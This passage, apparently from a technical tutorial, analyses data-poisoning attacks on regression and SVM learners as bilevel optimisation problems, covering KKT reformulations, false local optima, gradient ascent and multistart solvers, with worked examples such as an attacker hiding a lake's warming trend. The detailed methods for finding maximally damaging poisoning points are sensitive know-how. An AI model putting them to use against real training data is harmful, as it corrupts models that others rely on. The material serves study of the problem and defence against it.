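The products disappear if the attacker changes only labels. Mei and Zhu worked out such an attack on ordinary least squares, using the number of frozen days per year on Lake Mendota in Wisconsin from 1900 to 2000. The fitted slope is about $-0.1$ days per year, which indicates warming, and the attacker wants to hide the trend by making the slope zero or positive. Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the inputs, $y$ the vector of labels and $\delta$ the vector of changes to them. The gradient condition is $X^\top (Xw - y - \delta) = 0$, which is linear in $w$ and $\delta$ because the attacker does not change $X$. Finding the smallest total squared change that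 hides the trend is therefore a convex problem with an explicit solution, which changes each label in proportion to its influence on the slope. If the attacker minimises the sum of the absolute changes instead, altering a single year is optimal.

#### Logistic regression

Write $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$ for the logistic function. The derivative of the logistic loss $\log(1 + e^{-m})$ with respect to the margin $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. Since $m = y\,w^\top x$, the chain rule gives a gradient of $-\sigma(-y\,w^\top x)\,y\,x$ for one example. The single-level problem is

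$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{P \in \Phi,\; w} \quad & \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\!\left(1 + e^{-y_i w^\top x_i}\right) \\
\text{subject to} \quad & \lambda w = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma(-y_i w^\top x_i)\, y_i x_i + \sum_{k=1}^{q} \sigma(-y^p_k w^\top x^p_k)\, y^p_k x^p_k .
\end{aligned}
$$

The factor $\sigma(-y\,w^\top x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label. The fitted weight vector is the sum of the examples, each multiplied by its label and this probability, divided by $\lambda$. A poisoning point that the model already fits well contributes almost nothing. Since the probability is below 1, the contribution of a poisoning point $x^p_k$ has length at most $\|x^p_k\|/\lambda$.

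In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, Moreira Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) derive this problem for labels 0 and 1. They use second derivatives to confirm that the fitted model is unique wherever the attacker puts the points.

The constraint for logistic regression is more complicated than for ridge regression. The products $w_l x^p_{kl}$ appear inside $\sigma$, whose value then multiplies $x^p_{kj}$. The clean examples also contribute nonlinear terms, because $\sigma$ is S-shaped and neither convex nor concave. Holding the poisoning points fixed makes the ridge equations linear in $w$, but not the logistic ones. In both problems the attacker also maximises a convex function of $w$, which is another source of non-convexity.

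### Learners with constraints

Some learners restrict the weights. Suppose the learner minimises $L(D, w)$ subject to inequalities $g_i(w) \le 0$ and equations $h_j(w) = 0$. The gradient need not be zero at the optimum, because the direction that would lower the loss may lead out of the permitted region. The *Lagrangian* combines the objective and constraints in one function,

$$\mathcal{L}(w, u, v) = L(D, w) + \sum_i u_i\, g_i(w) + \sum_j v_j\, h_j(w),$$

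in which each constraint has a number attached, its *multiplier*. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions on $w$, $u$ and $v$ are:

- **Stationarity:** $\nabla_w \mathcal{L}(w, u, v) = 0$. The gradient of the loss exactly balances a weighted sum of the constraints' gradients.
- **Feasibility:** $g_i(w) \le 0$ and $h_j(w) = 0$. The weights satisfy the learner's constraints.
- **Sign conditions:** $u_i \ge 0$. An inequality can stop the weights from leaving the permitted region but cannot hold them at its edge if the loss falls towards the interior. The multipliers $v_j$ may have either sign.
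- **Complementarity:** $u_i\, g_i(w) = 0$. Either the inequality is tight, meaning that $g_i(w) = 0$, or its multiplier is zero. A constraint with room to spare has no effect on the balance of gradients.

For example, suppose the one-feature ridge regression requires a non-negative weight, perhaps because a larger house should never lower the predicted price. The constraint is $g(w) = -w \le 0$. On the clean data, the stationarity condition is $6w - 5 - u = 0$, and the solution is $w = 5/6$ with $u = 0$. After the attacker adds the point $(3, -3)$, the condition becomes $15w + 4 - u = 0$. The unconstrained solution, $w = -4/15$, violates the constraint, so the learner returns $w = 0$ and the multiplier is $u = 4$. This multiplier means that allowing weights down to $-\varepsilon$, for a small $\varepsilon$, would lower the training objective by about $4\varepsilon$.

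Replacing the lower level by these conditions gives the general single-level reformulation:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{P \in \Phi,\; w,\, u,\, v} \quad & A(w) \\
\text{subject to} \quad & \nabla_w L(D_0 \cup P, w) + \sum_i u_i \nabla g_i(w) + \sum_j v_j \nabla h_j(w) = 0, \\
& g_i(w) \le 0, \quad h_j(w) = 0, \quad u_i \ge 0, \quad u_i\, g_i(w) = 0 .
\end{aligned}
$$

Mei and Zhu introduced this form for poisoning. In some learners, including the SVM, the constraints contain the training data, so $g_i$ also depends on $P$, but the conditions keep the same form. The multipliers are now decision variables, although they do not appear in the attacker's objective. The resulting problem is a *mathematical program with complementarity constraints*, and the either-or choice in those constraints makes it hard for ordinary solvers.

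### When the replacement is exact

The single-level problem is equivalent to the bilevel problem only if the points that satisfy the KKT conditions are exactly the learner's optima.

Convexity ensures that every solution is an optimum. Suppose that $L$ and all the $g_i$ are convex in $w$, that the $h_j$ are affine (linear plus a constant), and that $(w, u, v)$ satisfies the KKT conditions. The Lagrangian is then convex in $w$, because no $u_i$ is negative, and stationarity means that $w$ minimises it. For any other permitted weight vector $w'$,

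$$L(D, w') \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}(w', u, v) \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}(w, u, v) \;=\; L(D, w) .$$

The left inequality holds because $u_i\, g_i(w') \le 0$ and $h_j(w') = 0$, and the final equality follows from complementarity and feasibility. So no permitted weight vector has a lower loss than $w$.

Without convexity, the KKT conditions can also hold at the learner's local minima, saddle points and maxima. The single-level problem would let the attacker pick weights that a learner who finds the global minimum would never return. Salas (2025), in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*, calls these extra points artifacts. If the true optima still satisfy the conditions, the artifacts can only make the attack look more harmful than it is.

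A learner's optimum may not satisfy the KKT conditions unless the constraints meet a regularity condition, also known as a constraint qualification. For convex problems the usual one is *Slater's condition*, which requires a permitted point $w$ with $g_i(w) < 0$ for all $i$. A learner that limits its weights to $\|w\|^2 \le r^2$ with $r > 0$ meets this condition, since $w = 0$ lies strictly inside the ball. Salas lists several alternatives, the simplest of which is that all the constraints are affine.

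Dempe and Dutta (2010), in *Is bilevel programming a special case of a mathematical program*, show that without regularity the single-level problem can exclude the correct solution. In one of their examples, the leader chooses a number $x$ to minimise $(x-1)^2 + y^2$, and the follower chooses $y$ to minimise $x^2 y$ subject to $y^2 \le 0$. The follower's only feasible choice is $y = 0$, so the leader's best choice is $x = 1$, with an objective value of 0. But the follower's stationarity condition is $x^2 + 2uy = 0$, which requires $x = 0$ when $y = 0$. The single-level problem therefore excludes $x = 1$, and its optimal value is 1. Slater's condition fails because no $y$ satisfies $y^2 < 0$. The constraint's gradient is also zero at $y = 0$, so no multiplier can balance the gradient of the follower's objective when $x \neq 0$.

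In another of their examples, the bilevel problem has a solution at $x = 0$, but the follower's multipliers grow without limit as $x$ approaches 0 and do not exist at 0. The single-level problem then has no solution, only choices of $x$ that get ever closer to the optimum. Such cases cannot occur if multipliers can be chosen to stay bounded along any convergent sequence of feasible points, a condition described in *Introduction to Mathematical Programming with Equilibrium Constraints (MPECs) and Bilevel Optimization* (2026).

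### Global solutions correspond

Dempe and Dutta prove that, under both assumptions, the two problems have the same global solutions. For a poisoning attack, suppose that the learner's problem is convex for every permitted $P$, and let $u$ stand for all the multipliers.

- If $(P, w)$ is a global optimum of the bilevel problem and Slater's condition holds at $P$, then $(P, w, u)$ is a global optimum of the single-level problem for every $u$ that satisfies the KKT conditions with $(P, w)$.
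- If $(P, w, u)$ is a global optimum of the single-level problem and Slater's condition holds at every permitted $P$, then $(P, w)$ is a global optimum of the bilevel problem.

Both results follow from the fact that $w$ is an optimal response to $P$ exactly when suitable multipliers exist. The attacker's objective does not depend on the multipliers, so adding them does not change the best value. Going from the single-level problem back to the bilevel one requires Slater's condition at every $P$, because otherwise the KKT conditions might exclude a better attack. If the learner's constraints involve only the weights, one check covers every $P$. Dempe and Dutta included a proof of this direction because they could not find a thorough one in print, although many authors relied on the result.

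These results concern the optimistic version of the bilevel problem. *KKT Reformulations for Single Leader and Multi-Follower Games* (Chaipunya, Thirumulanathan and Dutta, 2025) studies a leader with several followers, which would describe an attacker who poisons a public dataset that several organisations use. It shows that the global solutions can again differ if a follower's problem violates Slater's condition.

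### Local solutions may not correspond

Most solvers guarantee at best a local optimum, and the correspondence between the two problems is weaker for local optima. Under convexity and Slater's condition, a local optimum of the bilevel problem is also a local optimum of the single-level problem with any valid multipliers, but a local optimum of the single-level problem may not be one for the bilevel problem.

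Dempe and Dutta's simplest counterexample has one variable for each player. The follower maximises $y$ subject to $y \le 1 - x$ and $y \le 1 + x$, so its response is $y = 1 - |x|$. The leader minimises $(x-1)^2 + (y-1)^2$. Substituting the follower's response turns this objective into $2x^2 - 2x + 1$. The only local optimum is at $x = 0.5$, where the objective equals 0.5.

For the single-level problem, let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the multipliers of the two constraints. Stationarity requires $u_1 + u_2 = 1$, and complementarity requires the multiplier of any slack constraint to be zero.

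| Leader's choice | Follower's response | Multipliers $(u_1, u_2)$ | Leader's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x < 0$ | $1 + x$ | $(0, 1)$ | above 1 |
| $x = 0$ | $1$ | any non-negative pair that sums to 1 | 1 |
| $x > 0$ | $1 - x$ | $(1, 0)$ | falls to 0.5 at $x = 0.5$, then rises |

The point $x = 0$, $y = 1$ with multipliers $(0, 1)$ is a local optimum of the single-level problem. At any nearby feasible point $u_2$ is still positive, so the constraint $y \le 1 + x$ must be tight, which means that $x$ cannot be positive. The leader's cost is at least 1 at all these points. In the bilevel problem, however, increasing $x$ slightly lowers the cost. The single-level problem does not allow this step nearby because the multipliers would have to jump from $(0, 1)$ to $(1, 0)$.

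The leader could first change the multipliers from $(0, 1)$ to $(1, 0)$ while keeping $x = 0$, and then increase $x$. But the leader's objective stays at 1 while the multipliers change, so a method that looks for local improvement would find none. At $x = 0$, every pair of multipliers except $(1, 0)$ gives a false local optimum.

Benko and Mehlitz (2020), in *On implicit variables in optimization theory*, trace the problem to how local optimality depends on distance. The multipliers serve only to express which responses are optimal. Once they become decision variables, two solutions with nearly identical $x$ and $y$ can be far apart because their multipliers differ. Measuring distance in $x$ and $y$ alone would remove the false optima, but Benko and Mehlitz note that it is unclear how to identify local optima defined this way numerically.

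#### Ruling out false optima

Dempe and Dutta prove that a point is a local optimum of the bilevel problem if Slater's condition holds there and the point is a local optimum of the single-level problem for *every* valid choice of multipliers. A solver returns only one choice, and there may be infinitely many others to check. Under an additional regularity condition, it is enough to check the finitely many corners of the set of multipliers. In the example these are $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$, and checking $(1, 0)$ shows that the optimum is false. Without the additional condition, checking the corners can miss a false optimum. In another of their examples, where the follower's constraints are two discs, only the multipliers $(0.5, 0.5)$ reveal the error.

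The check is simple if the multipliers are unique, because the ones the solver chose are then the only ones to check. They are unique if the gradients of the tight constraints are linearly independent, as Zemkoho and Zhou (2020) point out in *Theoretical and numerical comparison of the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker and value function reformulations*. A unique fitted model does not guarantee unique multipliers. In the example with discs, the follower's objective is strongly convex and its response is always unique, but its multipliers are not.

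Multipliers can stay non-unique under small smooth changes to either player's problem, so non-uniqueness is not just a rare coincidence. Dempe and Dutta give an example of this in which the leader's best choice lies exactly where the follower's response has a kink, with three tight constraints on two variables. *Partial Lagrange Multiplier Expressions and Disjunctive Decompositions for Bilevel Optimization* (2023) states that the single-level problem usually has different local optima from the bilevel problem when multipliers are not unique.

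Another option is to avoid multipliers. Let $\varphi(P)$ be the lowest training loss the learner can reach on $D_0 \cup P$. The constraint $L(D_0 \cup P, w) \le \varphi(P)$, together with the learner's own constraints, also forces $w$ to be optimal. This *value-function reformulation* has the same local and global solutions as the bilevel problem, even without convexity or Slater's condition, but $\varphi$ rarely has a formula and may not be differentiable. Zemkoho and Zhou compared the two reformulations with a Newton-type method, mostly on problems from a public test library. The value-function version generally needed fewer iterations and less time, and gave more accurate solutions. Their tests cover only one family of algorithms, so we can't conclude from them which version is better for poisoning.

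When the learner's problem is convex, a false local optimum is still a feasible attack, because its weights are an optimal response to its poisoning points. The attacker can therefore achieve the computed damage, but a small change to the poisoning points could do more harm.

### Ridge and logistic regression have no multipliers

The false optima cannot arise for ridge or logistic regression. Their training problems have no constraints, so the KKT conditions reduce to the gradient equations and the single-level problem has only $P$ and $w$ as variables. A pair $(P, w)$ satisfies these equations exactly when $w = w^*(P)$, the unique fitted model. The single-level and bilevel problems therefore have the same feasible pairs and objective, so they have the same local and global optima.

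The correspondence also holds if the attacker thinks only about the poisoning points and maximises $A(w^*(P))$, with the weights out of sight. For this, a small change in $P$ must not make the fitted weights jump. Strong convexity guarantees it through the bound

$$\|w - w^*(P)\| \;\le\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\, \big\| \nabla_w L(D_0 \cup P, w) \big\| ,$$

which holds for every $w$. Take $w$ to be the fitted model for some other set of points $P'$. As $P$ approaches $P'$, the gradient on the right approaches zero, so the two fitted models approach each other. Nearby attacks thus produce nearby models, and a local optimum in $P$ alone is a local optimum in $P$ and $w$ together, and vice versa.

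Numerical solvers satisfy the equations only up to a tolerance, and the same bound shows how small that tolerance must be. If the gradient has length at most $\varepsilon$, the reported weights lie within $\varepsilon/\lambda$ of the weights the learner would fit. When $\lambda$ is very small, this error can be large enough to matter, so the attacker should retrain the model with the final poisoning points to measure the true damage.

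Even for these learners, a solver can stop at a local optimum that does much less damage than the most damaging attack, because the attacker's own problem is usually non-convex.

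## Why can a solver stop at a poor attack?

Even an attack with one poisoning feature, which can be solved completely by hand, has a local optimum where a solver can stop. The attack found there does only a ninth of the possible damage.

The clean data are the three points $(1, 0)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. The learner fits $y = wx$ by least squares without regularisation, so the clean data alone give $w = 1/3$. The attacker adds one point $(x, 1)$, with $x$ anywhere between $-4$ and $4$, and tries to maximise the sum of the squared errors on the clean points:

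$$A(w) = 2w^2 + (w-1)^2 = \tfrac{2}{3} + 3\left(w - \tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2 .$$

This clean loss is $2/3$ without an attack, and it grows as the weight moves away from $1/3$ in either direction. For every $x$ the learner's objective is strongly convex in $w$, so setting its gradient to zero gives the unique fitted model:

$$(3 + x^2)\,w = 1 + x .$$

The single-level problem is to maximise $A(w)$ over $x$ and $w$ subject to this equation and $-4 \le x \le 4$.

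### Finding every stationary point

The learner has no constraints and therefore no multipliers, but the attacker's problem now has an equation as a constraint. With a multiplier $\mu$ for that equation, the Lagrangian is

$$\mathcal{L}(x, w, \mu) = \tfrac{2}{3} + 3\left(w - \tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2 - \mu\left[(3 + x^2)\,w - 1 - x\right].$$

Inside the permitted range, both partial derivatives must be zero at an optimum:

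$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} = 6\left(w - \tfrac{1}{3}\right) - \mu\,(3 + x^2) = 0, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x} = -\mu\,(2xw - 1) = 0 .$$

The derivative with respect to $x$ is zero if $\mu = 0$ or $2xw = 1$. If $\mu = 0$, then $w = 1/3$, and the learner's equation becomes $x^2 = 3x$, so $x$ is 0 or 3. If $2xw = 1$, then $w = 1/(2x)$, and the learner's equation becomes $x^2 + 2x - 3 = 0$, so $x$ is 1 or $-3$. The ends of the range need a separate check, because an end point can be a local maximum if the loss is still rising there.

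| Poisoning feature $x$ | Fitted weight $w$ | Clean loss | Type of point |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −3/19 | 1.391 | End point, but moving inwards raises the loss |
| −3 | −1/6 | 1.417 | Global maximum |
| 0 | 1/3 | 0.667 | Minimum |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.750 | Local maximum |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0.667 | Minimum |
| 4 | 5/19 | 0.681 | Local maximum at the end of the range |

The attacks at $x = 0$ and $x = 3$ leave the model unchanged. At $x = 0$ the model predicts 0 whatever its weight, so the poisoning point has no influence on the fit. At $x = 3$ the clean model already predicts the label 1, so adding the point does not change the fit. These are the worst choices the attacker could make, yet they satisfy the first-order conditions, just as the best attack does.

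The chain rule explains why. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, write the gradient of the attacker's objective as a product of two factors: the response of the fitted parameters to the poisoning point, and the response of the objective to those parameters. In the example,

$$\frac{dA}{dx} = \frac{1 - 2xw}{3 + x^2} \cdot 6\left(w - \tfrac{1}{3}\right).$$

At $x = -3$ and $x = 1$, a small change in $x$ has no first-order effect on the fitted weight, because the weight is at its lowest or highest possible value. At $x = 0$ and $x = 3$, a small change in the weight has no first-order effect on the objective, because the weight equals the clean fit, which minimises the clean loss. In plain least squares with any number of features, if the attacker's objective is the loss on the clean training data, every set of poisoning points that leaves the clean fit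 unchanged satisfies the first-order conditions. Adding a little regularisation to the example moves these harmless stationary points to nearby values of $x$ but doesn't remove them.

### Gradient ascent from two starting points

Gradient ascent repeatedly moves $x$ a short way in the direction that raises the loss. The table shows the results of applying the rule $x \leftarrow x + 2\,\frac{dA}{dx}$, starting from $x = 0.5$ and from $x = -0.5$.

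| Step | $x$ from 0.5 | Clean loss | $x$ from −0.5 | Clean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.716 | −0.50 | 0.763 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.742 | −1.26 | 1.125 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.748 | −2.14 | 1.368 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.750 | −2.41 | 1.397 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.750 | −2.67 | 1.411 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.750 | −2.89 | 1.416 |

The search from $0.5$ converges to $x = 1$, which raises the clean loss by 12.5%, while the search from $-0.5$ approaches $x = -3$, which raises it by 112.5%. Even the starting point $x = -0.5$ raises the loss by more than 12.5%. Gradient ascent with short steps can't get from $x = 1$ to $x = -3$ because it would have to pass through $x = 0$, where the attack has no effect, and it never takes a step that lowers the clean loss.

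The sign of the derivative determines where a search with short steps ends. A search that starts below 0 ends at $-3$, one that starts between 0 and 3 ends at 1, and one that starts above 3 ends at 4. The set of starting points that lead to the same local optimum is that optimum's *region of attraction*. A solver for the single-level problem may follow a different path, because it can try pairs $(x, w)$ that violate the learner's equation. The regions then change, but the local optima stay the same.

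Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, drew a map of this kind for one poisoning point with two features. They trained an SVM for each position of the point in a square, measured the damage, and traced the path of their gradient ascent over the map. For a linear SVM, the path ended at a corner of the permitted region. For an SVM with a curved decision boundary, it ended at a local maximum of the hinge loss that also had the highest classification error in the square. The surface was non-convex in both cases, but the search did well. Such a map can't be computed for an image with 784 pixels, since even two values per pixel would require $2^{784}$ trained models.

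Biggio and colleagues also warn against starting the poisoning point too close to the boundary of the class whose label it carries. The search may then move the point to a position where its margin exceeds 1. There, neither the point nor a small change in its position affects the fitted SVM, so the search stalls. The gradient is zero throughout a region of such positions, whereas in the least-squares example it is zero at only a few isolated points.

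### Where the non-convexity comes from

The learner's problem is convex in $w$ for every fixed $x$, but the attacker chooses among *pairs* $(x, w)$ that satisfy the learner's equation, and these pairs lie on a curve. Both $(0, \frac13)$ and $(3, \frac13)$ satisfy it, but their midpoint $(1.5, \frac13)$ does not, since the learner's response to $x = 1.5$ is about 0.48. The curve bends because the equation contains the product $x^2 w$. The attacker chooses the poisoning feature $x$, which the learner takes as fixed data, so this term is a product of unknowns in the attacker's problem.

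The curve alone can create poor local optima. Suppose the attacker wants only to minimise the weight, which is a linear objective. The best attack is still $x = -3$, with $w = -1/6$. But the fitted weight falls as $x$ increases from 1 to 4, so a search that starts at $x = 2$ goes to $x = 4$ and stops with $w = 5/19$.

The objective is a second source of non-convexity. Maximising a *concave* function over a convex set is easy, but the clean loss is convex, so it can have a local maximum at each end of an interval. A solver can therefore stop at the lower maximum even if the feasible pairs lie on a straight line. For example, if the poisoning feature is fixed at $x = 1$ and the attacker instead chooses its label $y$ between $-1$ and 1, the fitted weight is $w = (1 + y)/4$, which is linear in $y$. The clean loss is 1 at $y = -1$, falls to $2/3$ at $y = 1/3$, and rises to 0.75 at $y = 1$. A local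 search that starts at $y = 0.5$ moves to $y = 1$ and misses the stronger attack at $y = -1$. Comparing both end points would find the stronger attack here, but with $q$ labels there are $2^q$ corners to compare.

Guedes-Ayala and colleagues point out that the maximum of a convex quadratic lies on the boundary of the feasible region. The best poisoning point can still have a feature value well inside the allowed range. In the example, the relevant boundary is that of the attainable weights, which run from $-1/6$ to $1/2$, and the attacker reaches the lower end at $x = -3$, inside the range of $x$.

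Algebra can move the non-convexity from one place to another. Let $t = xw$ be the model's prediction at the poisoning point. Multiplying the learner's equation by $w$ gives $3w^2 + t^2 = w + t$, and substituting this into the clean loss gives

$$A = 3w^2 - 2w + 1 = 1 - w + t - t^2 ,$$

which is concave in $w$ and $t$. The learner's equation becomes $3w + xt = 1 + x$. The objective is now the kind that is easy to maximise, and the only non-convex parts of the problem are the bilinear terms $xw$ and $xt$. Moreira Costa and colleagues carry out a more elaborate version of this step for logistic regression, and they too end up with a concave objective and bilinear equations. The problem has the same solutions as before, including $x = 1$ as a poor local optimum. The KKT reformulation likewise removes the nesting of one minimisation inside another but keeps the non-convexity.

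### What "locally optimal" promises

Guedes-Ayala and colleagues solved their continuous subproblems with Knitro, a commercial solver from Artelys. Knitro reports a locally optimal solution when a point satisfies the constraints and the first-order conditions within set tolerances, according to Artelys' *Termination criteria*. Gurobi's *Optimization Status Codes* defines LOCALLY_OPTIMAL the same way and lists it separately from OPTIMAL. The documentation of JuMP, a language for writing optimisation problems, describes the corresponding result as convergence to a stationary point.

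The point $x = 0$, $w = 1/3$ passes such a test with zero error, although it minimises the damage. Newton's method, applied to the first-order conditions from a start of $x = w = \mu = 0$, reaches it exactly in one step. Practical solvers usually adjust their steps to avoid converging to a minimum when they are maximising, but the stopping test does not rule out a minimum.

Checking the second derivative detects this kind of failure. Along the curve of fitted models, the second derivative of the clean loss is $2/3$ at $x = 0$ and $1/24$ at $x = 3$, and a smooth interior maximum cannot have a positive second derivative. At $x = 1$ it is $-1/4$, so this point is a local maximum, and checking nearby points will not reveal the much better attack at $x = -3$.

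A looser tolerance lets a search stop at more points. Jagielski and colleagues stop their gradient ascent when a round of updates changes the objective by less than $10^{-5}$. In the example, with the step size above, that rule would immediately stop any search that starts within about 0.05 of the harmless point $x = 3$.

If the learner is convex, the attacker can still carry out a locally optimal attack, so its damage is a lower bound on the worst case. The solver's message does not indicate how far the worst case lies above that bound. A defender who took the loss of 0.75 at $x = 1$ as the worst case would underestimate the possible increase by a factor of nine.

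When the whole problem is convex, the same message means that the point is a global optimum, as Artelys' *Return codes* explains. Moreira Costa and colleagues used the local solver Ipopt both to train the clean logistic regression and to compute the attack. They ran it once for the training, because the optimum is unique. For the attack, they ran it from five random starting points, kept the most damaging result, and noted that they had no guarantee of global optimality.

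When categorical features add whole-number variables to the problem, Knitro also reports an optimality gap, the distance between the best solution found and a computed limit on how good any solution could be. Artelys warns that this gap is reliable only for convex problems, because the limit comes from subproblems that Knitro may have solved only locally. A gap of zero on such a poisoning problem therefore does not prove that the attack is the best possible.

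Searches on real data also stop short of the best attack. Jagielski and colleagues compared gradient methods with a cruder attack that draws random points resembling the training data, then pushes every feature to one end of its range. On a dataset of malicious and harmless PDF files, the crude attack did 40% better against ridge regression, although gradient methods were generally stronger in the paper's main experiments. So the gradient searches had missed better attacks, because they either reached poor local optima or stopped early. In the worked example, trying both ends of the range gives a loss of 1.391 at $x = -4$, much higher than gradient ascent reaches from 0.5.

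### What several random starts add

The usual remedy is to run the solver from many random starting points and keep the best result. SAS's *The Nonlinear Programming Solver* describes the aim as placing at least one starting point in the region of attraction of every local optimum. In the example, the best attack's region covers half of the range, so one uniformly random start finds that attack with probability $1/2$, and at least one of five finds it with probability $31/32$, or about 97%.

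These odds can fall sharply as the number of variables grows. Suppose an attacker poisons ten separate copies of the example and treats them as one optimisation problem that maximises the total loss. A random start falls on the good side of zero in all ten copies with probability $1/1024$. According to Artelys' *Multi-Start*, Knitro by default tries ten starting points per variable, up to a maximum of 100. With 100 starts, the chance of finding the best attack is about 9%. But at least one of the 100 will almost certainly have eight or more of the ten points on the good side, so random starts can give a strong attack even when they miss the best one. The attacker could solve these copies one at a time, but in a real attack all the poisoning points influence the same weights, so the problem can't be split up this way.

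If several runs reach the same attack, that is weak evidence that it is the best possible one. All the starting points may lie in the region that leads to the same mediocre attack, especially if the region that leads to the best attack is small. FICO's *Xpress NonLinear multistart*, which documents another commercial solver, states that multiple starts "never provide a proof of global optimality". According to Artelys, finding the global optimum generally requires special knowledge of the functions involved, such as convex functions that bound them.

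Choosing the starting points more carefully may not help much either. Jagielski and colleagues tried many ways of selecting the initial feature values for their attacks on regression, and none was significantly better than picking training examples uniformly at random. In *Design of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression Using Bilevel Optimization*, Guedes-Ayala and colleagues use an iterative method that optimises the poisoning points in batches rather than all at once. The method revisits each batch while holding the other points fixed, so the solver can improve earlier choices, but each batch is still a non-convex problem that the solver handles only locally.

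## What changes when the learner has constraints or a loss with corners?

In ridge and logistic regression, the fitted model changes smoothly as a poisoning point moves. With a support vector machine (SVM), moving the point over some ranges doesn't change the model at all, and the model's response has kinks where it has no derivative. Learners whose weights must satisfy inequalities behave the same way. The KKT conditions still describe the response exactly in both cases, but they now include complementarity constraints, which violate the assumptions behind most solvers.

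### The SVM's optimality conditions

The hinge loss has a corner at a margin of 1, so it has no gradient there. Adding a variable $\xi_i$ for each example's loss replaces the corner with two linear constraints:

$$\min_{w,\,\xi} \; \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2 + \sum_i \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \xi_i \ge 0, \quad \xi_i \ge 1 - y_i w^\top x_i .$$

The sum covers the whole training set, including the poisoning points. Let $\alpha_i$ be the multiplier of the second constraint. Stationarity in $\xi_i$ makes the two multipliers for each example sum to 1, so $\alpha_i$ lies between 0 and 1. Stationarity in $w$ gives

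$$\lambda w = \sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i x_i .$$

Logistic regression has a condition of the same form, with the probability of the wrong label in place of $\alpha_i$. Substituting this expression for $w$ into the Lagrangian gives the *dual problem*, whose only variables are the $\alpha_i$:

$$\max_{0 \le \alpha_i \le 1} \; \sum_i \alpha_i - \frac{1}{2\lambda} \Big\| \sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i x_i \Big\|^2 .$$

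Let $u_i$ and $v_i$ be the multipliers of $\alpha_i \ge 0$ and $\alpha_i \le 1$. The KKT conditions of the dual are

$$y_i w^\top x_i - 1 = u_i - v_i, \qquad u_i, v_i \ge 0, \qquad u_i\,\alpha_i = 0, \qquad v_i\,(1 - \alpha_i) = 0,$$

together with the limits on $\alpha_i$ and the formula for $w$. At most one of $u_i$ and $v_i$ is positive, so $u_i$ is the amount by which the margin exceeds 1, and $v_i$ is the hinge loss. Complementarity sorts the training examples by margin:

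| Margin of the example | Dual variable $\alpha_i$ | Contribution to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | 0 | None |
| Exactly 1 | Between 0 and 1 | As much as the other conditions require |
| Below 1 | 1 | The full $y_i x_i / \lambda$ |

The examples with $\alpha_i > 0$ are the *support vectors*. Sabanayagam and colleagues use these conditions, with $\alpha_i$ rescaled, to study label flips. They point out that setting every $\alpha_i$ halfway between its limits satisfies all the inequalities strictly, so Slater's condition holds whatever the labels are. Replacing the SVM's dual with its KKT conditions therefore preserves the globally optimal attacks.

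The dual variables need not be unique. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and the training set contains a positive example at $x = 2$ and a negative one at $x = -2$. Both push the weight in the same direction, and the fitted weight of $1/2$ requires only that their dual variables sum to $1/4$. The predictions are still unique, because the regularised training problem has only one optimal weight vector and every optimal $\alpha$ produces it.

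An attacker therefore gains nothing by choosing among the dual solutions, but they make Dempe and Dutta's false local optima possible for the SVM.

### Points that leave the model unchanged

Some poor local optima belong to the bilevel problem itself. Suppose the follower minimises $w^2/2$ subject to $w \ge 0$ and $w \ge x$, so its response is $w = \max(x, 0)$. The leader chooses $x$ between $-1$ and 1 to maximise $w$. The best choice is $x = 1$, but every negative $x$ is also a local maximum, since small changes in $x$ leave $w$ at 0. A solver that starts at a negative $x$ finds a zero derivative and stops there, with $w = 0$. The second derivative, which exposed the harmless stationary points in the least-squares example, is also zero here, so checking it doesn't help.

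Mei and Zhu note that slightly moving a training point that is not a support vector leaves the model unchanged. Such a point behaves like a negative $x$ and causes the stall that Biggio and colleagues warned about.

An SVM with one feature can have other flat stretches. Take $\lambda = 1$ and a single clean example with feature 2 and label $+1$. The attacker adds a point with label $-1$ and a feature $x$ between $-4$ and 4, and tries to maximise the hinge loss on the clean example.

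| Poisoning feature $x$ | Fitted weight | Clean hinge loss | $\alpha$ of the clean example | $\alpha$ of the poisoning point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 to −2 | $1/2$ | 0 | $1/4$ | 0 |
| −2 to −1 | $-1/x$ | 0 | 0 | $1/x^2$ |
| −1 to −0.5 | $-x$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −0.5 to 1.5 | $1/2$ | 0 | $(1+2x)/4$ | 1 |
| 1.5 to 2.41 | $2 - x$ | $2x - 3$ | 1 | 1 |
| 2.41 to 4 | $-1/x$ | $1 + 2/x$ | 1 | $(2x+1)/x^2$ |

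The best attack is at $x = 1 + \sqrt{2}$, or about 2.41, where the clean loss is 1.83. A gradient search that starts below 1.5, which is 69% of the range, never moves. Below $-2$, the poisoning point is not a support vector. Between $-2$ and $-0.5$, it changes the weight, but only in the direction that helps the clean example, whose loss is already zero. Between $-0.5$ and 1.5, the poisoning point's $\alpha$ is at its maximum, but the clean example lies exactly on the margin, and its $\alpha$ adjusts to keep the weight at $1/2$. The gradient can therefore be zero even when the poisoning point is a support vector.

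### Attacks at a kink

The clean loss rises by 2 per unit of $x$ up to the best attack, then falls by about 0.34 per unit beyond it. The derivative does not exist at the optimum, so a solver that checks for a zero gradient will not meet its stopping condition there.

The derivative exists on either side of the kink, but a common shortcut can give the wrong value. Mei and Zhu's formula for attacking an SVM holds each $\alpha_i$ fixed while the features move, which is correct only if no training example lies exactly on the margin. At $x = 3$ in the example, the weight rises by $1/9$ per unit as the point moves outwards, because $\alpha$ falls at the same time. The shortcut ignores the change in $\alpha$ and gives a fall of $7/9$ per unit, so an attacker who followed it would move away from the best attack.

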